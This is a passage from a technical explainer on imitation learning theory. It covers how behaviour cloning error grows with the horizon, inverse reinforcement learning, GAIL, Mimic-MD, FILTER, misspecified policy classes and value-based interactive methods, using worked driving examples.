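Suppose the expert starts a 600-step drive by tossing a coin to choose between a route worth 600 points and one worth nothing. The choice raises or lowers the expected return by 300 points, so σ² is 90,000. With a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the first term is about 12 points. If the expert instead tosses a coin at every step, and each toss raises or lowers the return by only half a point, σ² is 150 and the first term is 0.5. One random choice with large consequences can therefore dominate the bound, even though small random variations in steering add little to it.

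More generally, if no single choice changes the expected return by more than μ, σ² is at most μ²H, so the first term grows no faster than the square root of the horizon. Recoverability can therefore help an offline learner too, but it limits only how much a mistake can reduce the expected return, and this argument also needs a limit on how much an unusually good choice can increase it.

Rajaraman and colleagues found a 1/n rate for stochastic experts in the tabular setting, which seems better than this. Their learner takes each action as often as the expert did in the same state at the same step, and chooses uniformly where it has no data. Minimising the log loss in this setting also copies the observed frequencies where there is data. The method's expected loss of reward is of order |S|H² · log(n) / n.

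The obvious proof gives a slower rate, because the gap between the observed frequencies and the expert's true probabilities shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. To avoid this, Rajaraman and colleagues compared their learner with one that always copies the first recorded action for each entry in the table. The two learners earn the same return when averaged over the datasets the expert might produce. The first recorded action is a random draw from the expert's choices, so the second learner loses nothing, on average, unless it reaches an entry with no data.

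One result averages the loss over all possible datasets, while Foster and colleagues' bound limits it with high probability for the dataset at hand. In the example with two routes, a learner trained on 10,000 demonstrations will typically choose the better route about half a percentage point too often or too seldom, which puts its return about 3 points above or below the expert's. These gains and losses cancel on average, so the expected loss is 0. But an engineer has only one dataset, and about half of all datasets will produce a learner that is worse than the expert. A bound that holds with high probability for a single dataset therefore has to allow for a gap of order 1/√n.

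### Experiments with different horizons

Foster and colleagues tested whether the horizon matters in practice by training neural networks to copy expert networks on tasks of different lengths. They scaled the rewards so that the maximum total reward was the same at every length, because a longer task would otherwise have more reward to lose.

Two of the tasks were Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged robot has to walk without falling, and the Atari spaceship shooter BeamRider. In both, the gap between learner and expert shrank with more demonstrations but did not systematically grow with the horizon. Under the older quadratic analysis, longer runs should have been clearly harder.

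These results agree with the theory but don't test all of its assumptions. Walker2d has continuous actions, which the finite-class bounds don't strictly cover. The expert was also a neural network, so a learner with a similar network could probably represent it, but that can't be assumed when the expert is human.

For text generation, Foster and colleagues had a network continue a string of nested brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order, which requires tracking all the open brackets. This test is harder to interpret because longer strings can require a more complex network as well as more steps. If performance gets worse with length, the cause may be a larger log|Π| rather than compounding error.

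### What interaction can still offer

The H/n lower bound describes a worst case, and interaction can help much more in other problems, for example by letting the learner explore. Suppose the two policies that disagree in snow also disagree about how to leave a certain lay-by, where the expert never stops. No number of snow-free demonstrations would reveal which policy is right. An interactive learner could drive to the lay-by once, ask the expert what to do, and so learn how to drive in snow. Ordinary DAgger wouldn't do this deliberately, because it visits whatever states its current policy reaches.

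The expert can also provide more information than an action, such as the returns that AggreVaTe collects. Foster and colleagues' bound treats every trajectory with a disagreement as if it could lose the full reward range R. This is far too pessimistic on a wide road, where most mistakes lose a point or less. A learner trained on returns can concentrate on avoiding the few mistakes that lose a lot of reward.

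A bound with a good rate can still be too loose to be useful. For NVIDIA's steering network, with up to 2^16,000,000 possible models, log|Π| can be as high as about 11 million. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 5% of R with the direct argument would then take more than 200 million demonstrations. A covering number or a measure of complexity that favours simple networks might greatly reduce this number, but the theorem is mainly useful for showing how the loss scales with the horizon.

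The guarantee also assumes that training finds the policy with the lowest log loss, that the demonstrations are independent, and that the policy class contains the expert. The last assumption matters most for the comparison with interaction. If every policy in the class sometimes disagrees with the expert, they may all be unable to complete a long trajectory without a mistake, and ρ can be close to 1 however many demonstrations the learner has.

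## Can practice in the environment replace further help from the expert?

Practice can replace further help from the expert if the learner can run its policy in the environment, or in a good simulator, and compare the results with the demonstrations. When the comparison covers whole trajectories, the error no longer grows quadratically with the horizon, because the comparison includes the later effects of the learner's mistakes. However, searching for a good policy this way can take exponentially long in the worst case.

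### Matching outcomes instead of actions

Good driving is a trade-off between many things, such as speed, comfort and distance from other cars, and few drivers could say how much weight they give to each. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, with unknown weights:

r(s) = w₁·φ₁(s) + … + w_k·φ_k(s)

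The return of a policy then depends only on its expected total for each feature. Suppose over 600 steps the expert spends an average of 580 steps in lane and 20 steps close behind another car, and the learner spends 575 and 22. These totals differ by 5 and 2, so if every weight lies between −1 and 1, the two returns differ by at most 7 points. Lecture notes from McGill University (2024) give this argument in general form. The learner can choose different actions from the expert, as long as its totals are close. According to notes from the University of Toronto, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the number of features, but not with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy.

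Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts from any policy and repeats two steps:

- Find the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin.
- Use reinforcement learning to find a good policy for those weights, and add it to the list.

Inferring a reward function from demonstrations in this way is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm stops after a small number of rounds with a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under the true reward, though it may not recover the true reward's weights.

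### Imitation as a game

The same procedure can be written as a game between two players. One picks a reward function f from a class F to make the expert look as much better than the learner as possible, and the other picks a policy to close the gap:

min over π in Π, max over f in F, of [ J(π*, f) − J(π, f) ]

Here J(π, f) is the return of π when f is the reward function. We can estimate J(π*, f) from the demonstrations and J(π, f) from practice, so the expert doesn't have to label anything new. If F contains the true reward function, the learner's true loss is at most the largest value of J(π*, f) − J(π, f) over all f in F.

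Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed that Abbeel and Ng's method fits this form, with weighted sums of features as the class F. A class this small can miss important differences between the learner and the expert. If no feature involves pedestrians, a learner can match the expert's total for every feature and still drive dangerously close to pedestrians.

A class that contains every possible function has the opposite problem, because it requires the learner to match the expert's distribution over states and actions exactly. A finite set of demonstrations leaves out almost all the states of a large environment, so the learner would have to avoid every state that happened not to be recorded.

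Ho and Ermon's own method, GAIL, lies between these extremes. A neural network learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and the policy earns reward for pairs that the network classifies as the expert's. Generative adversarial networks, which produce realistic images, are trained in a similar way. On simulated control tasks, GAIL outperformed the earlier methods that Ho and Ermon tested by a wide margin.

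### Why whole trajectories reveal drift

In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) used the game to classify imitation methods by what they compare. Here, a *moment* is an expected value, such as the average of a reward function along a trajectory. Some methods compare rewards and others compare *action values*, the total reward that follows from taking an action in a state. In the table, g is the average gap per step that remains after training, with each comparison scaled to the same range.

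| What the method compares | What it needs besides demonstrations | Worst-case loss | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards along whole trajectories | Practice | Order gH | Abbeel and Ng's method, GAIL |
| Action values in the expert's states | Nothing | Order gH² | Behaviour cloning |
| Action values in the learner's states | Practice and an expert who answers queries | Order gμH | DAgger, AggreVaTe |

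The bound for whole trajectories follows almost directly from the definition, since a gap of g at each of H steps adds up to gH. An action's value can be as large as H, so a scaled gap of g in action values can lose up to gH points at each step, or gH² in total. When the expert can take over after a mistake, no action loses more than μ points, so the total loss is at most gμH.

The earlier cliff-road learner shows the difference. It makes a wrong turn at the first step of one drive in ten, although its per-step error on the expert's states is only 0.001. When it practises, it spends 10% of its steps at the bottom of the cliff, which never appears in the expert's data. If the reward is one point per step on the road, the learner averages 0.1 points per step less than the expert, a gap a hundred times the cloning error. Over 100 steps the gap is 10 points, which is exactly the learner's loss.

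However, comparing trajectories doesn't reduce the risk of falling off the cliff. To get g down to 0.001, the learner can fall on only one drive in a thousand, which requires a per-step error of 0.00001 on the expert's states. Swamy and colleagues point out that when mistakes are irreversible, keeping g fixed as the horizon grows may require classification error to shrink in proportion to 1/H. The bound is therefore better partly because it uses a stricter measure of error.

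In experiments with simulated robots, cloning also recovered the best policy once it had enough data, which suggests these tasks involved little harmful drift. On HalfCheetah, one of the tasks, a method that compared whole trajectories learned a strong policy from far fewer demonstrations.

### When the learner knows the dynamics

In the ideal case, the learner is given the probability of every next state after every action, so it can compute the results of any policy without running it. Rajaraman and colleagues studied how much this information helps in the tabular setting, where every method has a worst-case loss of at least order |S|H²/n if the dynamics are unknown.

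Behaviour cloning can't use this knowledge. Every policy that copies the expert's recorded actions makes the demonstrations equally likely, whatever it does in the states they don't cover, so maximum likelihood gives no reason to prefer one of these policies over another. But a learner with a map of the roads can plan a route back to where the expert would have been.

Their algorithm, Mimic-MD, does this in four steps (MD stands for minimum distance):

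- Split the demonstrations into two halves.
- Copy the expert's action for every combination of state and step that appears in the first half.
- In the second half, take the trajectories that pass through at least one combination missing from the first half. Record how often they reach each state and action from that point on.
- Choose actions for the missing combinations so that the learner's own trajectories, computed from the known dynamics, match these frequencies as closely as possible.

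A trajectory with no missing combinations is the same for the learner and the expert, so it costs nothing. By step h, only a fraction of order |S|h/n of trajectories has met a missing combination. When a fraction p of trajectories is spread over |S| states, estimating its distribution from n demonstrations gives an error of order √(|S|p/n). With p = |S|h/n, this is |S|√h/n, and adding up the steps gives

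expected loss of order |S|H^(3/2) / n

With 50 states, 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, and ignoring constant factors, this reduces the bound from 50 points to 5.

Copying the expert where possible is an important part of the method. A learner that only matched the overall frequencies would have a bound of order H·√(|S|/n), or about 7 points here. This bound grows only in proportion to H, but halving it takes four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many for Mimic-MD's bound.

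*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) proves that Mimic-MD can run in polynomial time and that no method can improve on its dependence on H when there are three or more states. The paper's hardest example has a rare junction where the expert may turn either way, depending on the step. One road earns a point at every later step and the other earns nothing. The demonstrations don't show the expert's choice at a constant fraction of the steps. These unknown choices partly cancel out, as coin flips do, so the uncertainty about the reward at step h grows with √h instead of h. Adding this uncertainty over all the steps gives H^(3/2)/n.

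In this example the expert sometimes takes the worse road. If the expert were instead optimal and the learner knew it, a single recorded choice would show which road is better, and the loss would fall to order H/n, up to logarithms. The team proved such improvements only for small problems, and assuming an optimal expert doesn't help in the worst case when the dynamics are unknown.

The improvement from H² to H^(3/2) applies to learners that treat every time step separately. If the learner shares parameters across time steps, the bound for behaviour cloning grows only linearly in H, even without knowledge of the dynamics.

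### The cost of the search

Most learners don't know the dynamics and have to find a good policy by trial and error. If there are two actions at each of 30 steps, and every sequence of actions leads to a different place, there are about a billion possible trajectories. A reward at the end of one of them can't guide the learner's first action until the learner has found it. A cloned policy, by contrast, only has to choose between two actions in each of the 30 states on the expert's path.

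In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues proved that standard inverse reinforcement learning can need on the order of |A|^H steps of practice to come within half of the best possible return. It must also solve a new reinforcement learning problem each time the reward function changes. They found this odd because it turns imitation, a relatively easy problem, into a series of harder ones.

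One remedy is to start practice from states in the demonstrations. One version works backwards. It first places the learner in states the expert reached at the last step and trains a policy for that step. It then repeats this for each earlier step, using the policies already trained to finish each run. The amount of practice grows only polynomially with the horizon, because the learner never has to find these states by itself.

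Practice can teach the learner things that cloning can't. Suppose a road has three lanes, where the top and middle lanes earn a point per step and the bottom lane earns nothing. The expert always drives in the middle. The learner's policy for step 2 slips down a lane 10% of the time, and its later policies go straight. With cloning, the learner goes straight at step 1, as the expert does, and loses 9.9 points on average over 100 steps. With practice, the learner finds that it is better to move up at step 1, because a later slip then only takes the car to the middle lane and loses nothing. This works only if the game's reward functions don't penalise the top lane, so a class that requires too close a match to the expert would rule out the safer choice.

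The drawback is that the learner practises in states it may not reach when it starts from the beginning. In the worst case, the loss again grows with H². Swamy and colleagues therefore propose FILTER, which starts some runs from the expert's states and others from the learner's own. They could prove only a limited guarantee for this mixture, because a low average error over both kinds of run doesn't ensure a low error on either.

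They tested FILTER on simulated walking robots and mazes. With 25 demonstrations, cloning already matched the expert on the walking tasks, so they made these tasks harder by having the simulator replace some of the learner's actions with random ones. FILTER found good policies faster than standard inverse reinforcement learning in four of the five environments. In the mazes, where exploration is hardest, FILTER worked best when every run started from a state the expert had visited. For walking, starting only half the runs from such states worked better, perhaps because the robot also has to learn how to speed up from a standstill.

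Most simulators can easily start the learner in an arbitrary state, but a real robot can't be started halfway through a jump. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead keeps the learner close to the expert's states using methods from offline reinforcement learning, which learn from stored data. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) adds the expert's transitions to the learner's stored experience. The learner can then find out which states are valuable before it can reach them, which considerably sped up training on simulated robots.

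### Learning without seeing the expert's actions

Cloning is impossible if the demonstrations are videos that don't record the expert's actions. A learner that practises can still compare its own observations with the expert's.

The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) notes that matching the distribution of states doesn't generally ensure expert-like behaviour. For example, a car that drives round a circular track the wrong way visits the same positions as one that drives the right way. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) adapts GAIL to compare pairs of consecutive states, which would reveal the car's direction.

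Another approach is to train a model to predict which action led from one frame to the next, then use it to label the video. Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone*, explain why this offers no general guarantee. On an icy road, braking and coasting may both lead to the same next frame. If the learner mostly braked while collecting its training data, the model will predict that the expert braked too. The correct prediction depends on the expert's policy, which the learner is still trying to learn.

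The FAIL algorithm solves a separate game at each time step, starting from the first. It keeps the earlier policies fixed, tries random actions at the current step, and chooses a policy that makes the next observations resemble the expert's at the same time step. The algorithm requires neither the expert's actions nor the ability to start from arbitrary states.

FAIL has to limit the functions it uses to compare observations. No two camera images are exactly alike, so an unrestricted function could memorise the expert's frames and tell them apart from the learner's even if both drove identically. A predictor that memorises its training papayas overfits in the same way. But if the allowed functions are too limited, they may miss differences that affect later rewards, and the bound includes an extra error that more data can't remove.

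When that extra error is zero and the only reward is a single point at the end, the practice needed for a given loss grows as H⁵, far less than the exponential amount that reinforcement learning without demonstrations can need. With 50 steps, H⁵ is about 300 million, while 2^50 is about a quadrillion. In simulated reaching tasks with 50 steps and a reward only for success, FAIL clearly outperformed a version of GAIL that ignored actions. Its advantage was smaller on a 100-step swimming task, where GAIL sometimes did better. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because FAIL must train a separate policy for every step.

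### Starting from states the learner can reach

Practising from the expert's states is less useful if the learner can't do what the expert did. A robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point without having the strength to get there. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for policy classes that don't contain the expert.

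They showed that demonstrations can contain enough information even then. If the learner knows the dynamics, it can compare every pair of policies and choose one whose state-action distribution is close to the expert's. But a million policies form about half a trillion pairs, so this is impractical. Without further assumptions, no method is efficient in general. Even if the expert reveals the value of any action on request, the number of queries to the expert or a simulator grows in the worst case in proportion to the number of policies, which can be as large as 2^H.

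Their practical algorithm, GUITAR, needs an extra assumption about the policy class. It involves a quantity c, the largest gap at any point in training between how much the best possible actions in the expert's states would improve the current policy and how much the best policy in Π would. The largest gap is taken over all the policies and reward functions that might come up. Misspecification then adds at most cH to the loss, and no amount of practice can reduce this part. The bound is linear in the horizon H only if c stays constant. Since c can be as large as H, the bound may be no better than quadratic for a policy class that fits the task badly. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also acknowledge that c doesn't measure whether any policy could recover from a mistake, which is the main difficulty on a cliff road.

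Their theory suggests starting practice from the states that the best policy in Π would visit. Nobody knows this policy in advance, but other data, such as imperfect demonstrations by a robot with the same body as the learner, may cover similar states.

The team tested this in a maze where a barrier blocked the expert's route, so a simulated four-legged robot had to find another way. Of the methods that used practice, only GUITAR solved the task, while FILTER kept training in places the robot couldn't reach. But GUITAR's starting states came from an optimal policy for the blocked maze, which a real user wouldn't have. In other tests, the learner's limbs had different lengths from the expert's, so it couldn't be placed in the expert's poses. GUITAR learned faster than standard inverse reinforcement learning in these tests, again with starting states from an optimal policy, this time for the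 learner's own body. Cloning did poorly throughout.

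## What happens when the learner cannot represent the expert?

If the policy class does not contain the expert, behaviour cloning can return a policy that performs far worse than the best one in the class, however many demonstrations it is trained on. The gap can grow with the horizon. The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this, but extracting it appears to be computationally hard. An interactive learner can model how good each action is instead of what the expert would do.

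### Why the closest imitator may drive badly

The general bound for ordinary ERM compares the selected model only with the best model in the class, so it holds even when no model in the class is perfect. With enough drives, behaviour cloning therefore finds a policy whose per-step error on the expert's states is close to the lowest in Π.

However, the policy with the lowest per-step error may not be the best driver. Suppose Π contains only two policies for 600-step drives beside a cliff, where any mistake sends the car over the edge:

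- The snow-blind policy is wrong on every frame when it snows, which happens on one drive in a hundred, and is otherwise always right. Its per-step error is 0.01.
- The careless policy makes exactly one mistake on every drive, at a random step. Its per-step error is 1/600, or about 0.0017.

Cloning with the 0-1 loss picks the careless policy, and more data only makes this choice more certain. But the careless policy goes over the edge on every drive and loses about 300 points on average, while the snow-blind policy loses 6.

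If Π also contained the expert, a single demonstration would rule out the careless policy. Since Π does not contain it, both policies make mistakes on the training data, and ERM has to compare how many each makes.

ERM could still choose correctly here if it minimised the trajectory error, the share of drives on which a policy makes any mistake. The general bound applies to this loss too. With a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the trajectory error of the policy ERM chooses would be at most 6 percentage points higher than that of the best policy in the class.

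This loss is hard to use in practice because it doesn't split into separate terms for each step and provides no useful gradient for training. It also fails if the expert's policy is stochastic, because even a perfect imitator will then differ from some of the expert's recorded choices.

### The approximation factor

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied how close a learner can get to the best policy in a misspecified class. They measure error by D², the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's trajectories and the expert's, and look for guarantees of the form

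D²(learner) ≤ C · min over π in Π of D²(π) + statistical error

where the statistical error shrinks to zero as the number of demonstrations grows. C is the *approximation factor*. With unlimited data, a learner with a factor of 1 would match the best policy in the class, and one with a factor of 100 might be a hundred times further from the expert. When the expert is deterministic, the loss of return is at most R · D², so C also limits how much return the learner can lose through misspecification.

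For behaviour cloning with the log loss, C can grow with the horizon. Suppose that drives last 100 steps and that it snows on one drive in a thousand. Π contains a snow-blind policy and a hesitant one, and both output probabilities:

| | Snow-blind policy | Hesitant policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability it gives the expert's action | 0.1 at each step in snow, otherwise 1 | 0.9 at the first step, then 1 |
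| Drives on which it departs from the expert | 0.1% | 10% |
| Squared Hellinger distance, D² | 0.002 | 0.10 |
| Expected log loss per drive | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Cloning picks the hesitant policy, even though it departs from the expert a hundred times as often as the snow-blind policy and has about fifty times the D². It does so because the snow-blind policy incurs a log loss of 2.3 at every step of a snowy drive, or 230 in total, although the drive can only go wrong once. On 200-step drives this total would double, and cloning would pick a hesitant policy that departed from the expert on up to 37% of drives, compared with 21% at 100 steps. Rohatgi and colleagues use a very similar example to show that the problem persists with unlimited data.

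They also proved that cloning's factor is at most of order H · log W / δ. Here δ is the acceptable probability of failure, and W is the largest ratio between the probability that the expert gives an action and the probability that a policy in Π gives it, which is 10 in the example. The limit depends on δ because, in a small dataset, one unlucky drive with a huge log loss can determine which policy cloning selects.

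Two changes make cloning more robust. The first is to train on several separate parts of the data and choose among the resulting policies using held-out demonstrations and a bounded score, which removes the factor 1/δ at little computational cost. The second deals with W, which is infinite if a policy ever gives zero probability to an action the expert takes. If the learner knows the probability that the expert gave to each recorded action, it can minimise

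−log[ (1 − λ) · π(a | s) + λ · π*(a | s) ]

with a small λ, such as 1/(H²n). The expert's share keeps the logarithm finite, and log W becomes log(Hn). These probabilities are often available when one neural network imitates another, but a human driver can't supply them.

### A barrier for step-by-step training

Neither change removes the factor H, and Rohatgi and colleagues proved that, in general, no method that works step by step can remove it. Their theorem covers any learner that chooses each step's policy using only its own earlier choices and the expert's policy up to that step. When each step has a separate policy, this includes every method that minimises a sum of per-step losses. It also includes some interactive methods, such as forward training. More data can't help, because the learner already has the expert's exact policy for the steps so far.

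The proof embeds a "consistency game" in the learning task. To see the difficulty in a small game of this kind, suppose a 10-step drive takes place on one of 1,024 equally likely roads, and every policy available for a given step is wrong on at least one road. Each step has a shortlist of roads, and the learner can limit its error to any single road on that list. The first shortlist has 512 roads, and each later one is a random half of the one before, so only one road is left at step 10.

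A learner given all ten lists in advance would choose the last remaining road every time and fail on one drive in 1,024. A step-by-step learner has no information about which roads will stay on the list. At each new step, its current choice drops off half the time, and it must then pick another road to get wrong. By the end, it has chosen 5.5 different roads on average, and it fails on all of them. With H steps and 2^H roads, its failure rate is (H + 1)/2 times that of the learner given every list in advance.

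The best policy's error is tiny both in this game and in the general theorem, where the smallest D² is 2^(−H), so multiplying it by H makes no practical difference. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave open whether a stronger example exists. The hesitant-policy example doesn't have this limitation, but it applies only to the log loss.

### A constant factor and its computational cost

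A method from statistics, the *ρ-estimator*, achieves a constant factor by comparing policies on whole trajectories. For each policy π, it looks for the rival π′ that beats it by the most, and it then chooses the π with the smallest such defeat:

min over π, max over π′, of Σᵢ τ( p_π(trajectory i) / p_π′(trajectory i) ), with τ(x) = (1 − √x) / (1 + √x)

The environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio, so the learner doesn't need to know them. The function τ lies between −1 and 1, so no single demonstration can contribute more than 1, however badly a policy predicts it.

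In the example with 10,000 demonstrations, about ten drives are snowy, and each adds 1 to the score against the snow-blind policy, for a total of about 10. Each of the other 9,990 drives adds about 0.026 to the score against the hesitant policy, for a total of about 263, so the snow-blind policy wins easily. With the log loss, the snow-blind policy would lose, because its total would be about 2,300 and the hesitant policy's about 1,050.

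The ρ-estimator's statistical error is of order log(|Π|/δ)/n, as in the realizable case. But the estimator is hard to compute, because the learner has to search over pairs of policies and the score depends on a product over all the steps, so it can't be split into per-step losses.

Rohatgi and colleagues asked whether a faster method could do as well for a simple kind of language model, which scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of fixed features. Minimising the log loss is computationally easy for these models, but they proved that achieving a much better factor is computationally hard if *learning parity with noise* is hard, which is a standard assumption in cryptography.

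In that problem, each example is a string of random bits with a label indicating whether a secret subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Linear algebra quickly recovers the subset if all the labels are correct, but no efficient method is known if some are flipped at random. Rohatgi and colleagues spread the information in such a label over the H tokens of a sequence, so that each token on its own looks almost random. One could then use a learner with a small approximation factor to solve the parity problem.

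This rules out efficient algorithms whose factor grows more slowly than every power of H, but not those with a factor such as √H. It doesn't apply if the learner can see the expert's probabilities.

When there are only two possible tokens, a learner can reduce the factor to order H/K by treating each block of K tokens as one prediction and applying a version of the ρ-estimator to each block. For sequences of 1,000 tokens, blocks of ten would lower it from order 1,000 to order 100. However, the time and the number of demonstrations that the theorem requires grow roughly exponentially with K².

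### A constant factor for a different measure

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, proved that ordinary log-loss training does achieve a constant factor if error is measured by the *forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

KL = E[ log( p_π*(trajectory) / p_π(trajectory) ) ], for trajectories from the expert

Minimising the expected log loss is the same as minimising this quantity, since the expert's probabilities don't depend on π. Log-loss training is therefore ERM for the quantity in the guarantee, as in ordinary supervised learning. The KL divergence of a whole trajectory also equals the sum of the expected divergences at each step on the expert's states, so per-step errors add up without an extra factor of H.

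This is consistent with Rohatgi and colleagues' result, because the two measures can rank policies differently. The expert in the table is deterministic, so the KL divergence equals the expected log loss, which is 0.23 for the snow-blind policy and 0.11 for the hesitant one. The hesitant policy is the best in the class by this measure, and cloning correctly selects it.

The dependence on the horizon H also remains, but it is now in the error of the best policy instead of the factor that multiplies that error. On drives twice as long, the snow-blind policy would still fail on one drive in a thousand, but its KL divergence would double.

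Xu and colleagues call the growth found with the Hellinger distance an artifact of the metric, which seems too strong. If departing from the expert ruins a drive, the hesitant policy ruins a hundred times as many drives as the snow-blind one, whichever measure we use. The KL divergence limits the loss of return, but the limit can be very loose. For the snow-blind policy, it allows departures on up to 21% of drives, when the true figure is 0.1%.

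The result also requires the strong assumption that log(π*(a | s) / π(a | s)) never exceeds some number G for any policy π in the class. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) point out in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* that every policy the learner might choose must then give positive probability to every action the expert might take. A deterministic policy that disagrees with the expert in even one state violates the assumption.

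G also affects how much data the learner needs, because the statistical error is of order HG · log(|Π|/δ)/n. For 100 steps, a G of 2.3, a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.39 if we ignore constants, compared with 0.0017 for the ρ-estimator's D². Xu and colleagues proved that linear growth with H is unavoidable for the KL divergence, and that in a misspecified class it remains even if all the steps share parameters. They see accepting this growth as a good trade, since more demonstrations reduce statistical error but not an approximation factor.

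### Asking the expert when no policy is perfect

DAgger's bound on the loss of return, μH · (ε_N + γ_N), accounts for misspecification through ε_N, the error of the best single policy on the states collected during training. But the average regret, γ_N, may not shrink, because follow-the-leader can alternate forever between two bad policies.

*Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) solved this for any finite class of deterministic policies. Its algorithm, MFTPL-P, trains a group of policies in each round and mixes their decisions. Each policy learns from all the expert's labels so far, plus its own random set of noisy examples. Because the noise differs between policies, they don't all switch at once when the leader changes, so the mixture changes more gradually.

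The algorithm needs a subroutine that finds the policy with the fewest mistakes on any dataset, a problem that is hard for many policy classes. It also needs a source of states that covers everywhere a policy might go. For example, if some policy spends 40% of its time in a field, the share of field images in the source must be at least a fixed fraction of 40%. Li and Zhang also tested a simpler version, Bootstrap-DAgger, which doesn't need this source. Both versions outperformed DAgger and behaviour cloning on several simulated control tasks.

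Low regret doesn't guarantee that the learner finds the best policy in the class, because ε_N measures every policy on states that other policies reached. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one policy wrongly turns into a side road on about half its drives but acts correctly once there. A second policy almost never enters the side road, but would make an even larger error there.

If training starts with the first policy, the data contain many states on the side road, where the second policy looks worse. A learner that refits to these data therefore keeps the first policy. Liu and colleagues proved that a broad family of DAgger-style objectives fails in this way on at least a quarter of training runs, even after many drives.

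One remedy is to give less weight to states that the policy under evaluation would rarely reach. If the expert reveals its full action probabilities, this weighting gives interactive learning a constant approximation factor for the Hellinger distance, the same as the ρ-estimator achieves offline. But the algorithm keeps a separate weight for every policy in the class, which is impossible when the policies are large neural networks.

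### Learning what actions are worth

A learner can match the expert's return without reproducing the expert's trajectories. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* that guarantees based on the distance between distributions can therefore be far too pessimistic.

Suppose there are 1,000 junctions, each with two equally good turns, and the expert has a fixed habit at each one. There are 2^1000 possible sets of habits, so a policy class containing all of them has a log|Π| of 693. But every such expert has the same *value function*, Q*(s, a), the expected reward from state s onwards if the learner takes action a and the expert then takes over.

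*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) introduced OVI (On-Policy Value-Based Imitation Learning), an interactive algorithm that needs a function class containing Q* but not a policy class containing the expert. AggreVaTe also uses Q*, but it has to observe rewards to estimate it, whereas OVI uses only the expert's actions.

The method relies on an exact formula for the loss of return, which follows from handing control from the expert to the learner one step at a time:

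J(π*) − J(π) = Σₕ E[ Q*(sₕ, expert's action) − Q*(sₕ, learner's action) ], for states the learner reaches

The learner doesn't know Q*, but it can look for the candidate function that makes this gap largest. Since Q* is one of the candidates, the true loss can't exceed the total of these largest gaps. OVI trains a separate policy for each step, as forward training does:

- Drive to step h using the policies already trained, and ask the expert what to do in the states reached there.
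- Start with a policy for step h that chooses uniformly among the actions.
- Find the candidate Q under which the expert's actions look best compared with the current policy's.
- Multiply the policy's probability for each action by exp(ηQ(s, a)), where η is a small step size, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.
- Repeat the last two stages many times, and average the resulting policies.

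The number of expert labels needed depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions, but the other terms are large. The bound requires on the order of H⁵R⁴/x⁴ labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, to ensure that the learner loses at most x points. With H = 100, R = 1 and x = 0.1, that is 10^14. A variant reduces the number of labels to order H³R²/x², or 10^8, but doesn't reduce the amount of driving. The theorem shows that learning is possible in principle with a small class of value functions, but it can't be used to estimate how much data a real system would need.

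### Why the value function isn't enough offline

Viano and colleagues proved that an offline learner can't rely on the value function alone. Suppose a driver can turn left or right at the start of a two-step drive. A left turn always earns a point. A right turn leads to a junction where one exit earns a point and the other earns nothing. The expert knows which exit earns the point, so Q* is 1 for both first turns, but the expert always turns left.

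Two candidate value functions differ only at the junction's exits, and the demonstrations never show the junction. A learner that chooses actions only by their value goes right half the time and, when it does, takes the wrong exit half the time. It loses a quarter of a point on average, however many demonstrations it has. An interactive learner needs to ask the expert only once at the junction.

Behaviour cloning would succeed here by copying the left turn. But if there are many starting places and the safe turn differs between them, it needs a demonstration from almost every one. Viano and colleagues proved that with two steps and two candidate value functions, any offline method can need on the order of |S|/x demonstrations to lose at most x points, where |S| is the number of states.

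Even an interactive learner needs to know more than the reward function. A driver may know which destination earns a point without knowing which turn leads there. The value function contains this information because it accounts for the consequences of each turn.

### Experiments with smaller networks

Viano and colleagues tested OVI on four standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. The experts were neural networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. The learners' networks also had two hidden layers, but with 2 to 64 units in each, on the assumption that a smaller network would be less able to represent the expert's policy. Offline methods received ten expert trajectories, while interactive methods received ten rounds of labels on their own trajectories. The team repeated each test 50 times.

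With 64 units per layer, behaviour cloning and DAgger performed well on all four tasks. Their returns fell as the networks shrank, while OVI performed well even with two units per layer. SPOIL, an offline method that also used value functions, generally deteriorated faster than OVI. This suggests that OVI's advantage comes from combining value functions with interaction.

In another test, on an artificial task with many equally good policies, OVI reached the expert's return much faster than DAgger. OVI's trajectories stayed as different from the expert's as they were at the start, while DAgger's gradually became more similar. A user who wants the robot to behave like the expert, not just score as well, might therefore prefer DAgger.

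These tasks are small, and the experiments used a simplified OVI with one policy for all steps, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theory also assumes that one of the candidate functions is exactly Q*. A small network may be unable to represent Q* either, and Viano and colleagues leave the effect of that misspecification open.

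## What happens when the expert sees more than the learner?

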